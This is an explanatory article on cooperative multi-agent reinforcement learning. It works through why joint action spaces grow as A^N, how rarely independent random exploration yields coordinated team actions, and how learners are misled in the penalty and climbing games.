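# Exponential joint action spaces in cooperative multi-agent control, and why random exploration rarely produces coherent team behaviour

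## Joint actions and how their number grows

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots or the units in a computer game, act in the same environment and learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. At each time step, every agent picks one action from its own list, and what happens next depends on the combination of all their actions. With N agents and A actions each, there are A^N combinations, which is an enormous number even for quite small teams. Agents usually explore by acting at random some of the time. In a large team, separate random choices seldom produce teamwork, so the agents can train for a very long time without ever receiving the reward that teamwork would bring.

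### A team that has to lift together

N robots and one heavy object are on a square grid with L cells on each side. At each step, every robot chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay where it is, or lift. Robots may share a cell. The object rises, and the whole team gets a reward, only if all N robots are beside it and choose "lift" at the same step.

Researchers have studied similar tasks for years. In the box-pushing benchmark of *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012), a large box moves by one cell only if both agents push it at the same time. Getting it to the goal earns 100, each agent loses 0.1 per step, and an agent that bumps into a box it cannot move loses 5, so a failed attempt at cooperation scores worse than no attempt. The Push-Box task in *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) places two agents and a box in a 15 × 15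 grid, and both agents must push in the same direction at once. *Multi-agent Exploration with Sub-state Entropy Estimation* (2023) describes the chance of finding the right positions and pushes in such a game as "remarkably low" without demonstrations or hand-made hints.

An *agent* is anything that selects actions and learns from the results, such as a robot in the lifting task. The *state* is a full description of the environment at one time step, here the positions of the object and every robot. An agent's *observation* is the part of the state it has access to, often less than the whole, such as the contents of the cells within two steps of it. An *action* is one of the options available to an agent. A *joint action* is one action for every agent, taken at the same time step, such as (lift, lift, move left) for three robots. Because the robots choose simultaneously, none can wait to see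 what the others do.

A task is *cooperative* when all agents receive the same reward. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, a survey of coordination problems, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) point out that this removes any conflict of interest, since whatever is best for one agent is best for all. The remaining difficulty is coordinating the agents' separate choices.

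A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a joint policy is one such rule per agent. An *action value*, or Q-value, is the estimated total future reward of taking a certain action in a certain state, with distant rewards usually counting for less. *Q-learning* is a method for learning these values from experience. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then shifts the old estimate part of the way towards a better one:

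Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

An agent that always took the action with the highest current value would never find out about the others. The standard remedy is *epsilon-greedy exploration*. With probability epsilon, the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest current value. Epsilon commonly starts high and shrinks during training.

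There are two obvious ways to apply this to a team. An *independent learner* learns values for its own actions only and treats its teammates as part of the environment. A *centralised learner* treats a in the formula as the joint action, as if the team were one agent with a very long list of actions. Much recent work takes an approach between these two, called *centralised training with decentralised execution*. The learning algorithm has access to every agent's observations and actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone.

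In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. If every robot stands at the object and lifts, that is an equilibrium. The joint policy in which no robot ever lifts is also an equilibrium, because a robot that starts lifting by itself gains nothing. An equilibrium can therefore be far from the best the team could do.

### From a product to an exponential

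If each robot has six actions, two robots have 6 × 6 = 36 joint actions, because any action of the first can be paired with any action of the second. A third robot raises the number to 36 × 6 = 216. In general, the number of joint actions is the product of the sizes of the agents' action sets. For N agents with A actions each, it is A^N.

Taking base-10 logarithms gives log(A^N) = N log A, so the number of digits in the joint action count grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team. Each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions by A, and doubling the team squares the count.

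Matignon and colleagues illustrate the growth with seven agents that have six actions each, as in the lifting task with seven robots. If each agent keeps a table of values for only its own actions, the team stores 7 × 6 = 42 values per state. If the agents store values for joint actions, each table needs 6^7 = 279,936 values per state.

With larger teams, the number of joint actions becomes impractically large. In *Growing Action Spaces*, Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) trained teams of 50 to 100 units to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Each unit had 17 actions: it could move in eight directions, make an "attack-move" in eight directions, or stop. One scenario had a team of 80 marines, which gives 17^80, or about 2.7 × 10^98, joint actions. Listing each marine's actions separately would take only 1,360 entries. An eighty-first marine would add 17 entries to those lists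 but multiply the number of joint actions by 17.

*Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a blog post from the University of Edinburgh research group UoE Agents, accepts that the number of joint actions grows exponentially when each new agent brings its own body and controls, as a robot does. Papers often leave out this condition. Designers also use several agents to divide up one fixed problem, and then the number of joint actions doesn't grow. The post's example is a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with k possible settings, so there are k^1000 ways to set the plant. If N agents each take an equal share of the variables, each has k^(1000/N) actions, and the number of joint actions is still (k^(1000/N))^N = k^1000. The formula A^N still holds, but A falls as N rises. For the lifting robots and the marines, A stays constant as agents are added.

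### States multiply as well

In most of these tasks the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the count for a push-box game, and the same count applies to the lifting task. Each of the N agents and the object can be in any of L² cells, so there are (L²)^(N+1) = L^(2(N+1)) states. On a 15 × 15 grid, each additional robot multiplies the number of states by 225 and the number of joint actions by 6.

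| Robots (N) | Values per state, separate tables (6N) | Joint actions (6^N) | States on a 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 50,625 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | about 11.4 million |
| 3 | 18 | 216 | about 2.6 billion |
| 5 | 30 | 7,776 | about 1.3 × 10^14 |
| 7 | 42 | 279,936 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

The last column grows faster than the one before it, and it affects independent learners too. The 42 values are for a single state, and a robot with access to the full state needs six values for every state. Short-range observations reduce the number of distinct situations, but two situations that require different actions may then look the same to the robot.

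Neither count measures difficulty directly. Liu and colleagues observe that the reward in the push-box game depends only on where the box is, and the box has 225 possible positions on this grid however many agents there are. A method that can find and use such structure has much less to explore than the table suggests.

### Storing, choosing and trying

A large joint action set causes three separate problems, and a method that removes one may have no effect on the others.

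The first problem is storage, because a table over joint actions needs A^N entries for every state. Neural networks avoid the table by computing a value from a description of the state and the actions, with far fewer parameters than there are joint actions. However, the network then has to estimate values for combinations the team never tried from the few that it did.

The second problem is finding the best joint action once the values have been estimated. A centralised learner needs the maximum over joint actions to choose what to do and to compute every Q-learning update. If the values have no special structure, it must check all A^N of them. Independent learners avoid this search because each compares only its own A actions. The search can also be fast if the team's value function has a suitable form, such as a sum of one term per agent.

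Third, a larger joint action space takes more experience to explore. A team carries out one joint action per time step, so it needs at least A^N steps in a given state to try each of them once. Random choice takes longer because it repeats some joint actions before trying others. Liu and colleagues calculate that in a single-state, two-player game with m joint actions, drawn uniformly at random, seeing all of them takes m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) steps on average, which grows like m ln m. For two robots with 36 joint actions, that is about 150 steps. For seven robots, the same formula gives about 3.7 million steps, all in one state. If rewards are noisy, trying each joint action once gives little information about its value.

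Extra memory and faster search don't solve this third problem. Even if the seven robots could store every value and find the largest one instantly, the table would contain no information about the reward until the first successful lift, so searching it before then would not help.

Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, show that experience can run short even when there are few joint actions. In their simulation, two predators hunt two prey on a small grid, and every animal has five actions. An independent learner stores 5 values per state, and a centralised pair stores 25. The 5 × 5 grid has about 280,000 states and the 8 × 8 grid about 11.3 million. All the teams trained for 200,000 episodes. In one version, the two predators always took the joint action that their shared table rated highest, except when exploring. On the 5 × 5 grid, in 14 to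 27% of visits to a state, the pair had never tried the top-rated joint action in that state. On the 8 × 8 grid, the share was 80 to 94%.

An untried action can be rated highest because all values started at zero and most rewards in the task were negative, so actions the predators had tried tended to look worse than untried ones. Other starting values might give different percentages, but Atif and Atif did not test any. The jump between the grids also comes from the number of states, since the pair has 25 joint actions on both. A second comparison, on the 8 × 8 grid, comes closer to isolating the effect of joint actions. Independent learners had never tried their top-rated action in 51 to 82% of visits, against 87 to 94% for centralised learners that chose their moves separately from the joint table. The longer list of joint actions therefore worsened the coverage problem that the number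 of states had already created.

Independent learners need only short tables and can choose actions quickly, but exploration is still hard, even though each learner has only a handful of actions to try. A robot can try "lift" a thousand times and still know little about lifting, because the result each time depended on what the other six robots were doing.

### How the problem entered the literature

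*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), the standard early reference, compared independent Q-learners with agents that shared information, using hunters that chased randomly moving prey on a grid. In the last set of experiments, a capture required two hunters, each in the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters tended to learn to head straight for a prey. They succeeded when both picked the same one and failed when they split up, and their performance kept fluctuating. Tan attributed this to the hunters ignoring each other, since a hunter could not tell whether its partner was near or far. Adding the partner's position to each hunter's input slowed learning at first but clearly improved hunting in the end.

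Tan also warned that this remedy scales badly, because the state space can grow exponentially with the number of agents. This warning was about states rather than joint actions. Each hunter still chose among its own four moves, and the experiments included no table of joint actions.

*Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) made joint actions central. It described multiagent Markov decision processes, in which several agents with the same utility function jointly control one system. The team can be treated as a single decision-maker whose actions are the joint actions, so single-agent planning and learning methods apply in principle, but this decision-maker has A^N actions to choose from. Separate agents also have to settle on the same plan when several are equally good. Boutilier considered conventions imposed in advance and learning as ways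 to do this, and concentrated on breaking the problem up so that agents could coordinate state by state.

A team of N agents with ten actions each has 10^N joint actions. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) give this example in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, where they list the exponential growth of joint actions among the main challenges of the field and add that it makes some algorithms impractical for large teams. Farquhar and colleagues (2019) wrote that in cooperative control of N agents, random exploration of this exponentially large set is "highly unlikely to produce sensical behaviours". They used this point to motivate a training method that starts with the whole team taking one common action and later splits the team into groups.

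Farquhar and colleagues did not calculate a probability for "highly unlikely". Doing so would require knowing how many joint actions work, as well as how many there are. When all seven robots stand beside the object, exactly one of their 279,936 joint actions lifts it. In a different task with the same seven robots and six actions, half of the joint actions might work, and random exploration would find one almost at once.

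## How often independent random choices line up

A joint action is *coherent* if it belongs to G, the set of joint actions that the task rewards in the current state. A sequence is coherent if every joint action in it is coherent. Working out how often random agents behave like a team is then a counting problem. When the seven lifting robots are beside their object, G contains only one joint action.

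Fernandez, Warnell and colleagues (2024) formalise this idea in *Multi-Agent Synchronization Tasks*. They divide each agent's actions into neutral ones, which need no partner, and synchronisation actions, which do. A joint action is positive if at least two agents choose synchronisation actions and the team can expect more future reward from it than from any all-neutral joint action. It is negative if at least one agent chooses a synchronisation action and the team can expect less future reward from it than from any all-neutral joint action. In their example, two people who lift heavy furniture together can move it, but if one lifts alone, someone may get hurt. In the lifting robots' task, by contrast, a failed attempt only wastes a step, so there are positive joint actions but no negative ones.

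### When every agent chooses uniformly

Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Cordial Sync* that when agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. If each of the N agents picks uniformly among A actions, every joint action has probability 1/A^N. The probability of choosing a coherent joint action, meaning one in G, is therefore |G|/A^N.

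| What seven robots with six actions must do | Joint actions that work | Chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| All lift | 1 | 1 in 279,936 |
| All choose the same action, whichever it is | 6 | 1 in 46,656 |
| Exactly one lifts | 7 × 5^6 = 109,375 | 39% |

The chance of one exact joint action is A^(−N), and the chance that all agents choose the same action is A^(1−N). Each added agent divides both chances by A. The last row also has 279,936 joint actions, but so many of them work that random choice finds one within three steps on average.

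Tasks in which agents must spread out lie between these extremes. Suppose each of N agents picks one of N posts at random, and the team needs every post filled. N! of the N^N joint actions do this, so the chance is N!/N^N. For eight agents this is 40,320/16,777,216, or 0.0024, about once in 416 steps. One particular assignment of agents to posts would come up about once in 16.8 million steps. The chance of filling every post still falls exponentially with team size, roughly as √(2πN) × e^(−N), and for 20 agents it is about 1 in 43 million.

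Now suppose that exactly one agent must act at each step, for example to go through a narrow door, and that each agent acts with probability 1/N. The chance of success is

N × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1)

If each of n agents acts with probability 1/n, the chance that exactly one acts is 0.50 for two agents, 0.40 for seven and 0.37 for a hundred, and it tends to 1/e (about 0.368). The number of joint actions grows exponentially, but the chance of success levels off because it depends on the share of joint actions that work. However, each agent must act less often as the team grows. If fifty agents each act with a fixed probability of 1/6, exactly one acts on only 0.1% of steps.

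Agents that choose independently can also fail to coordinate after training. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents on Escape Room, a game in which a door opens if enough agents pull a lever at the same step. Each agent has its own reward and is penalised for pulling, so this is a social dilemma rather than a cooperative task. One training method encouraged the agents to share the penalty across episodes, so every agent pulled some of the time. With five agents and three needed, each pulled at the first step with probability 0.35. Independent choices at that rate would produce exactly three pullers in 18% of episodes, which matches the observed share. With three agents and two needed, the predicted share was 44% and the observed share was 46%.

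These teams lost about a quarter of the best possible return, which Mohamed and colleagues attribute to the wrong number of agents pulling. More information about who had pulled so far did not reduce the loss. A better pulling rate would not have solved the problem either, because even at 0.6, the best rate for getting exactly three pullers out of five, independent agents would succeed only 35% of the time.

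A higher chance of lining up doesn't necessarily make a task easier to learn. In a predator-prey game that Fernandez and colleagues designed, predators next to a prey must all attempt a capture at the same step. A capture earns a reward of 10, and a failed attempt incurs a penalty of 2. In one version, predators have one capture action and five ordinary actions, so two predators that choose uniformly succeed with probability 1/36, or 2.8% (ignoring moves that the grid blocks). In another version there are two capture actions, and the pair must choose different ones, which happens with probability 2/49, or 4.1%. The best of the three learning methods they tested did well on the first version but only moderately on the second, where random success is more common. With three predators per capture, every method failed. Without the penalty, all three methods learned to capture prey in pairs, and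 two also learned to do so in groups of three. In this game, the penalty for failed attempts explains more of the difficulty than the rarity of successful ones.

*Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2023) describes two agents that must both choose "pick up" beside a heavy object, and calls this cooperation highly unlikely under random exploration. If each agent has six actions and both already stand beside the object, uniformly random choices succeed on average once in 36 steps, which isn't rare. For so small a team, most of the difficulty must come from getting both agents to the object and from the fact that agents in training usually explore far less than they would by choosing uniformly at random.

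### Random departures from current behaviour

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, an agent picks at random from its A actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that currently looks best. It therefore takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε + ε/A, since a random draw can also land on it, and each of the others with probability ε/A. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this formula.

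Suppose a team has settled into some behaviour, and the reward improves only if k particular agents each switch to one particular other action at the same step, while the other N − k carry on as before. The number k is the *coordination order*: the number of agents that must depart from their present behaviour at the same step before the reward improves. Since the agents draw independently, the chance of the improvement at any one step is

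(ε/A)^k × (1 − ε + ε/A)^(N−k)

With N = 5, A = 6, ε = 0.1 and k = 3, this probability is (0.0167)^3 × (0.9167)^2, or about 3.9 × 10^(−6). The team makes the right change once in about 257,000 steps on average. It has a 37% chance of not having made the change after that many steps, and needs about 770,000 steps for a 95% chance of making it.

| Coordination order k | Average wait at ε = 0.1 (steps) | Best fixed ε | Average wait at the best ε (steps) |
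|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 0.24 | 61 |
| 2 | 4,674 | 0.48 | 723 |
| 3 | 257,000 | 0.72 | 3,617 |
| 4 | 14.1 million | 0.96 | 7,629 |
| 5 | 778 million | 1 | 7,776 |

At ε = 0.1, each additional agent that has to switch makes the wait 55 times longer. More exploration shortens the wait a great deal. The chance of the right joint switch is highest when each agent's probability of departing from its best-looking action, ε(A − 1)/A, equals the share of agents that have to switch, k/N, or at ε = 1 if no smaller ε reaches that value. But at ε = 0.72, an average of three of the five agents depart from their current behaviour on each step, so the team can hardly carry out anything it has already learned.

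Team size matters less in this calculation than k. If the other agents' actions make no difference, the second factor drops out and the chance is (ε/A)^k, or 1 in 216,000 for k = 3, regardless of team size. The wait is also shorter if the agents are interchangeable. If any three of the five can make the switch while the other two carry on, there are ten possible trios, and the average wait falls from 257,000 steps to about 25,700.

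The closest published term to coordination order is *coupling factor*, which *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses for the minimum number of agents that must coordinate before the team receives any reward. The coupling factor depends only on the task, while the coordination order also depends on what the agents already do. A lift that needs seven robots has a coupling factor of seven. If four of the robots already lift whenever they are beside the object, the coordination order is three.

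Exploration is common in a team. Matignon and colleagues define *global exploration* as the probability that at least one agent explores, 1 − (1 − ε)^N, and *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same measure. At ε = 0.1, this probability is 41% for five agents and 99% for fifty. When exploration occurs in the team of five, however, usually only one agent is exploring, which adds noise to its teammates' rewards without testing any new teamwork. Three or more of the five choose randomly on the same step only 0.9% of the time, and even then they must be the right three and choose the right actions.

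Reducing epsilon during training makes such coincidences even rarer. If ε = 1/t at step t and training never stops, a single agent will keep making any given departure from its current behaviour, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. For two agents with six actions each, the chance of one particular double departure at step t is 1/(36t²), and these chances add up to only 0.046 over an endless run. If the agents' highest-valued actions don't change during the run, the pair has a more than 95% chance of never trying the combination.

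In *MESA*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied learning in a climb game where a team earns 1 if all agents choose one special action, slightly less (1 − δ) if none does, and nothing otherwise. They proved that when two agents learn a simplified value function for m joint actions, uniform exploration needs a number of steps at least proportional to m/δ before the learned values rank the best joint action first. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the bound rises to m/(δε) for a fixed ε of at most one half, and becomes exponential in m/δ for ε = 1/t. These bounds cover more than the wait for a first success, because the learner must also overcome the many rewards of 1 − δ it collects along the way.

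### Coordination that has to last

If the agents draw new random actions independently at each step, and each joint action is coherent with probability p, the chance of L coherent steps in a row is p^L. Two robots that must both choose "right" succeed on 1 in 36 uniform draws, so the chance of five successes in a row is 1 in 60 million. For the three-agent change at ε = 0.1, the chance of two in a row is 1.5 × 10^(−11).

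This formula assumes that a failure undoes all progress. Suppose instead that the robots are pushing a box, and that a failed push leaves the box and both robots in place. The team then needs five successful pushes in total rather than in a row, which takes 5 × 36 = 180 steps on average. Most tasks are somewhere in between. In a push-box game, for example, a failed push leaves the box in place, but the random moves carry the agents away from it.

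Liu and colleagues found that two agents can be enough to make waiting for success by chance impractical. They tested Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration on Push-Box and on two tasks with doors and switches, giving a reward only on completion. After three million steps, Q-learning scored 0.00 on all three, where 1.00 would mean success in every test episode. In one of the door tasks, the agents still spent most of their time in the starting room after 1.5 million steps. The researchers also tried adding small rewards for partial progress, which shorten the sequences that agents must produce by luck. Q-learning then scored 1.58 on Push-Box, slightly more than the 1.38 scored by the researchers' own coordinated method.

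Even a single agent rarely produces a long sequence of actions by chance. In the two-player model of *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), an exploring agent reaches a site d steps away in exactly d steps with probability ε(ε/2)^(d−1). Even at ε = 1, the chance for a site ten steps away is 1 in 512. If three agents had to make such trips at the same time and acted independently, the chance that all three would succeed would be 1 in 512³, or about 1 in 134 million.

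Random draws also interrupt sequences that a team has already learned. For five agents with six actions each to follow their current policies for ten steps, all 50 of their actions must be greedy. At ε = 0.1, the chance of this is 0.9167^50, or 1.3%. The team therefore rarely gets to try a new behaviour that can begin only after such a sequence. An agent that picks one exploratory behaviour and follows it for L steps needs one favourable draw instead of L.

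### Independent moves cancel out

In some tasks the agents' moves have to add up rather than match exactly, for example when a formation has to cross a map. Let x_i be the move of agent i along one axis, with mean zero and variance σ². If the moves are independent, their variances add, so

Var[(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N)/N] = Nσ²/N² = σ²/N

The typical size of the team's average move is the square root of this, σ/√N.

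If 100 robots choose uniformly among the six actions of the lifting task, each robot moves one cell to the right with probability 1/6, one cell to the left with probability 1/6, and otherwise stays put along that axis at each step, so σ² = 1/3. After 300 steps, ignoring walls, the typical (root-mean-square) displacement is √(300/3) = 10 cells for a single robot and √(300/(3 × 100)) = 1 cell for the centre of the team. If all the robots had used the same random draws, the centre would typically have moved 10 cells, and if they had all walked steadily to the right, it would have moved 300. The robots spread out, but the team's centre stays close to where it began. A shift of half a cell in the centre's position in one step would be almost nine standard deviations from the mean.

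When independent random actions all drive the same body, they mostly cancel, and the body just trembles. Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated limbs in *DEP-RL*. A single learner controlled all the muscles, rather than a team of agents, but the arithmetic is the same. If n actuators each supply 1/n of the maximum total force and receive independent noise, the variance of the total force falls as 1/n. Stronger noise can compensate only up to a point, because each actuator has a maximum force. Noise that is positively correlated across actuators doesn't cancel in this way, because the variance of the total then also includes n² − n covariances between actuators.

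Schumacher and colleagues tested the prediction on an arm with two joints. They replaced its two control signals with 600, and averaged each group of 300 to get the command for one joint. By the formula, the typical random command shrinks by a factor of √300, or about 17. As predicted, the hand reached much less of the available space with independent noise. Noise that was correlated over time but not across actuators also covered less of the space as the number of signals grew. Only a controller that coordinated the actuators, strengthening movement patterns as they appeared, covered the whole space however many signals there were. In a separate task, a simulated human with 18 muscles had to hop, and the standard learning algorithm never received a reward.

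Wei, Zuo and Sui (2026), in *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow*, derived the same rate for a chain of joints with a fixed total length. When every joint angle varies independently, the variance of the tip's position falls as 1 over the number of joints. In their illustration, independent noise was still adequate with up to about ten joints. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) describes the same cancelling among muscles that should act together, but warns that correlated noise is not guaranteed to do better than independent noise. The correlation has to suit the body, because activating two muscles that pull in opposite directions also cancels their forces.

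### Trying every joint action once

A team that doesn't know which joint actions work may have to try them all. For two agents with six actions each, Liu and colleagues' formula gives an average of about 150 steps, which is the sum of the waits for each new joint action. If the agents have already tried i − 1 of the m joint actions, the next random draw is new with probability (m − i + 1)/m, so the next new one takes m/(m − i + 1) steps on average. Adding these waits from i = 1 to m gives the formula, m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). Probability textbooks call this the coupon-collector problem. The later joint actions take most of the time. With 36 joint actions, the first 18 take about 24 steps and the other 18 take about 126.

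The agents can avoid repeats by coordinating on the least-tried joint action. Liu and colleagues proved that the agents then need exactly m steps, here 36. In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) extended the random case to larger teams and found that the average number of steps grows at least as fast as N × A^N.

Coordinating their choices therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of roughly N ln A, but the number still grows as A^N. Seven robots with six actions each need 279,936 steps to try every joint action if they coordinate, compared with about 3.7 million if they choose at random, a 13-fold reduction. If they only have to find one rewarded joint action, coordination cuts the average by only about half, from 279,936 steps with random choices to about 140,000 with a systematic sweep that avoids repeats.

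Much larger savings are possible if the rewards have a simple structure. Liu and colleagues considered a two-player game with l actions per player in which the payoff depends on only one player's action, but the players don't know which player that is. Testing each player's actions separately finds the best payoff in at most 2l steps, while working through the joint actions can take l² − l + 1. With six actions per player, that is at most 12 steps instead of up to 31. By the same reasoning, seven players with six actions each would need at most 42 steps instead of up to 233,281.

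## What learners conclude from uncoordinated trials

A failed trial uses up a step and also changes the learners' estimates, often in the wrong direction. When its six teammates choose uniformly at random, a robot that lifts beside the object succeeds on average once in 6^6 = 46,656 attempts. Suppose a successful lift earns the team a reward of 1. If failed lifts carry no penalty, "lift" has the highest average reward of the robot's six actions, though only by about 0.00002. If the team instead loses 0.0001 for every robot that lifts in vain, "lift" has the lowest average. A robot that chooses actions by their average reward will then stop lifting, probably before the team has lifted anything.

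### The penalty game and the climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this problem in two games small enough to work out by hand. In each game, two agents each choose action a, b or c, and both receive the payoff for that pair of actions. Each game has a single state, and the agents play it repeatedly.

In the *penalty game*, the agents earn 10 if both choose a or both choose c, but a mixture of the two brings a penalty k. Action b is safe. With k = −100, the payoffs are:

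| First agent | Second agent: a | Second agent: b | Second agent: c | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | −100 | −30 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| c | −100 | 0 | 10 | −30 |

The last column assumes that the partner chooses uniformly, so action a averages (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30. The game is symmetric, so the second agent gets the same averages. Both actions that can earn 10 therefore look worse than the action that can earn at most 2. This is true for any penalty worse than −8.

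Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty from 0 to −100 and averaged the results over 100 trials. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents ended up at one of the two best outcomes. At −100, they almost always settled on (b, b). With small penalties, a or c sometimes got a high estimate early on by chance, and the agents could then settle on a payoff of 10.

The *climbing game* has a single best outcome:

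| First agent | Second agent: a | Second agent: b | Second agent: c | First agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Second agent's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

Action c is best on average for both agents, so the learners began by playing (c, c), which has a payoff of 5. This is not an equilibrium. Once its partner was reliably choosing c, one agent found that switching to b raised the payoff to 6. The partner then switched to b as well, which raised it to 7, and they stayed there. Each improvement required only one agent to change its action. Moving from 7 to 11 has a coordination order of two because both agents must switch to a together, and an agent that tries a alone gets −30. *QSIM* (2026) still uses a rearranged version of this game to test whether algorithms can escape a local optimum.

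### Good actions with bad averages

*Relative overgeneralisation* occurs when an agent prefers an action because it does well on average with teammates' random choices, even though another action is part of the best joint action. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) traces the term to R. P. Wiegand's thesis on cooperative coevolution. In that method, each agent has a population of candidate actions, and the algorithm scores a candidate by pairing it with candidates from the other populations. More of these partners come from a wide region of fairly good combinations than from a narrow peak, so the search moves towards the wide region.

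Learners can settle on a worse joint action even without heavy penalties for miscoordination. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) gives an example in which two agents receive 10 if both choose a and nothing if only one does. They receive 5 for (b, b), 6 for a mixture of b and c, and 7 for (c, c). Averaged over the other agent's three actions, the reward is 3.33 for a, 3.67 for b and 4.33 for c, so learners that go by averages tend towards 7 instead of 10.

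Wei and Luke add that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. To prove this for two agents facing uniformly random partners, suppose each agent has only two actions. Let the better matched outcome have reward M, the worse one m, and the two mismatches x and y. The first agent is misled only if M + x < m + y, and the second only if M + y < m + x. Adding these gives M < m, which contradicts M being the larger reward, so at most one agent is misled.

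With three agents, however, two actions are enough. Suppose a team earns 0.5 if all three agents lift, 0 if none do, −1 if one does and −2 if two do. With random teammates, an agent earns −1.125 on average by lifting and −1 by not lifting. All three agents therefore learn not to lift, although lifting together is best.

A related idea, the *shadowed equilibrium*, compares worst cases instead of averages. As Matignon and colleagues define it, a joint policy shadows an equilibrium if the lowest payoff after one agent departs from the equilibrium is less than the lowest payoff after one agent departs from that policy. In the climbing game, a lone departure from (a, a) or (b, b) can give a payoff of −30, but a lone departure from (c, c) never gives less than 0, so (c, c) shadows both equilibria. The two usually occur together, but not always. Wei and Luke's game misleads learners that rely on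 average payoffs, yet nothing shadows (a, a), because the lowest payoff after a lone departure is 0 from both (a, a) and (c, c).

### Why joint values helped so little

Claus and Boutilier tested whether agents coordinate better when they don't average over their partner's actions. Their *joint-action learners* observe those actions and keep a separate value for each joint action. In a simpler game, where two agents had two actions each and earned 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, these learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent ones.

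The reason is the way they choose. A joint-action learner counts how often its partner has taken each action, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and computes

expected value of a = Σ Q(a, b) × P(partner chooses b)

where the sum runs over the partner's actions b. Suppose an agent in the penalty game has learned all nine payoffs exactly. If its partner has so far chosen at random, the agent still gets −30 for a, just as an independent learner would. It has the information that (a, a) pays 10, but its choice rule averages that information away.

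The counts also change slowly. After one agent in the climbing game switched from c to b, its partner needed a long run of new observations to outweigh the earlier ones.

### Too little exploration and too much

An agent's averages improve once its teammates stop choosing at random, but exploring less may not be enough in a large team. In a team of fifty with ε = 0.1, at least one agent explores on 99.5% of steps (1 − 0.9^50), so practically every reward an agent receives depends partly on a random action.

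Uncoordinated trials can severely distort a learner's estimates. Suppose fifty robots must all lift together, each has six actions, and all have already learned to lift. At ε = 0.1, when one robot lifts, there is only a 1.4% chance that all 49 teammates lift too, so its experience would suggest that lifting nearly always fails.

The penalty game with k = −100 shows why no single exploration rate solves the problem. If the partner has settled on a and uses epsilon-greedy exploration, a averages 10 − 40ε and b averages 2ε/3, so a looks better only when ε is below about 0.25. Above that rate, the agents would abandon a good arrangement they had already found. If the partner has settled on b instead, a averages −30ε and b averages 2 − 4ε/3, so b looks better at every exploration rate. A low rate therefore helps the agents keep the good outcome once they have it, but gives neither agent a reason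 to move towards it.

Reducing the exploration rate ε as the team grows makes the estimates less noisy but makes simultaneous exploration very rare. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 small actuators that had to work together to push an object to a goal. Each actuator explored with probability 0.0005, so at least one of them explored on about 13% of steps. Any two particular actuators would explore on the same step only once in four million steps on average.

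Exploration can also undo what a team has learned, which Wei and Luke call *optimal policy destruction*. In one of their runs, on a climbing game with random rewards, both agents rated action *a* highest after about 2,000 steps. They kept exploring, the resulting penalties lowered *a*'s rating, and at around step 2,500 they switched to (*c*, *c*). As a remedy, Wei and Luke had agents stop exploring altogether once their exploration fell below a set level. This often helped, but the agents don't all stop at the same moment, and stopping too early can leave them stuck with a bad choice.

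The timing matters a great deal even for ordinary Q-learning. Matignon and colleagues used *softmax* exploration, which favours actions with higher estimates and has a "temperature" that sets how random the choices are. In the penalty game with k = −100, they started the temperature at 5,000 and lowered it by a fixed percentage on each of 3,000 rounds:

| Temperature reduction per round | Trials in which agents learned a best joint action |
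|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 61.7% |
| 0.5% | 84% |
| 0.3% | 96.6% |
| 0.2% | 73.4% |

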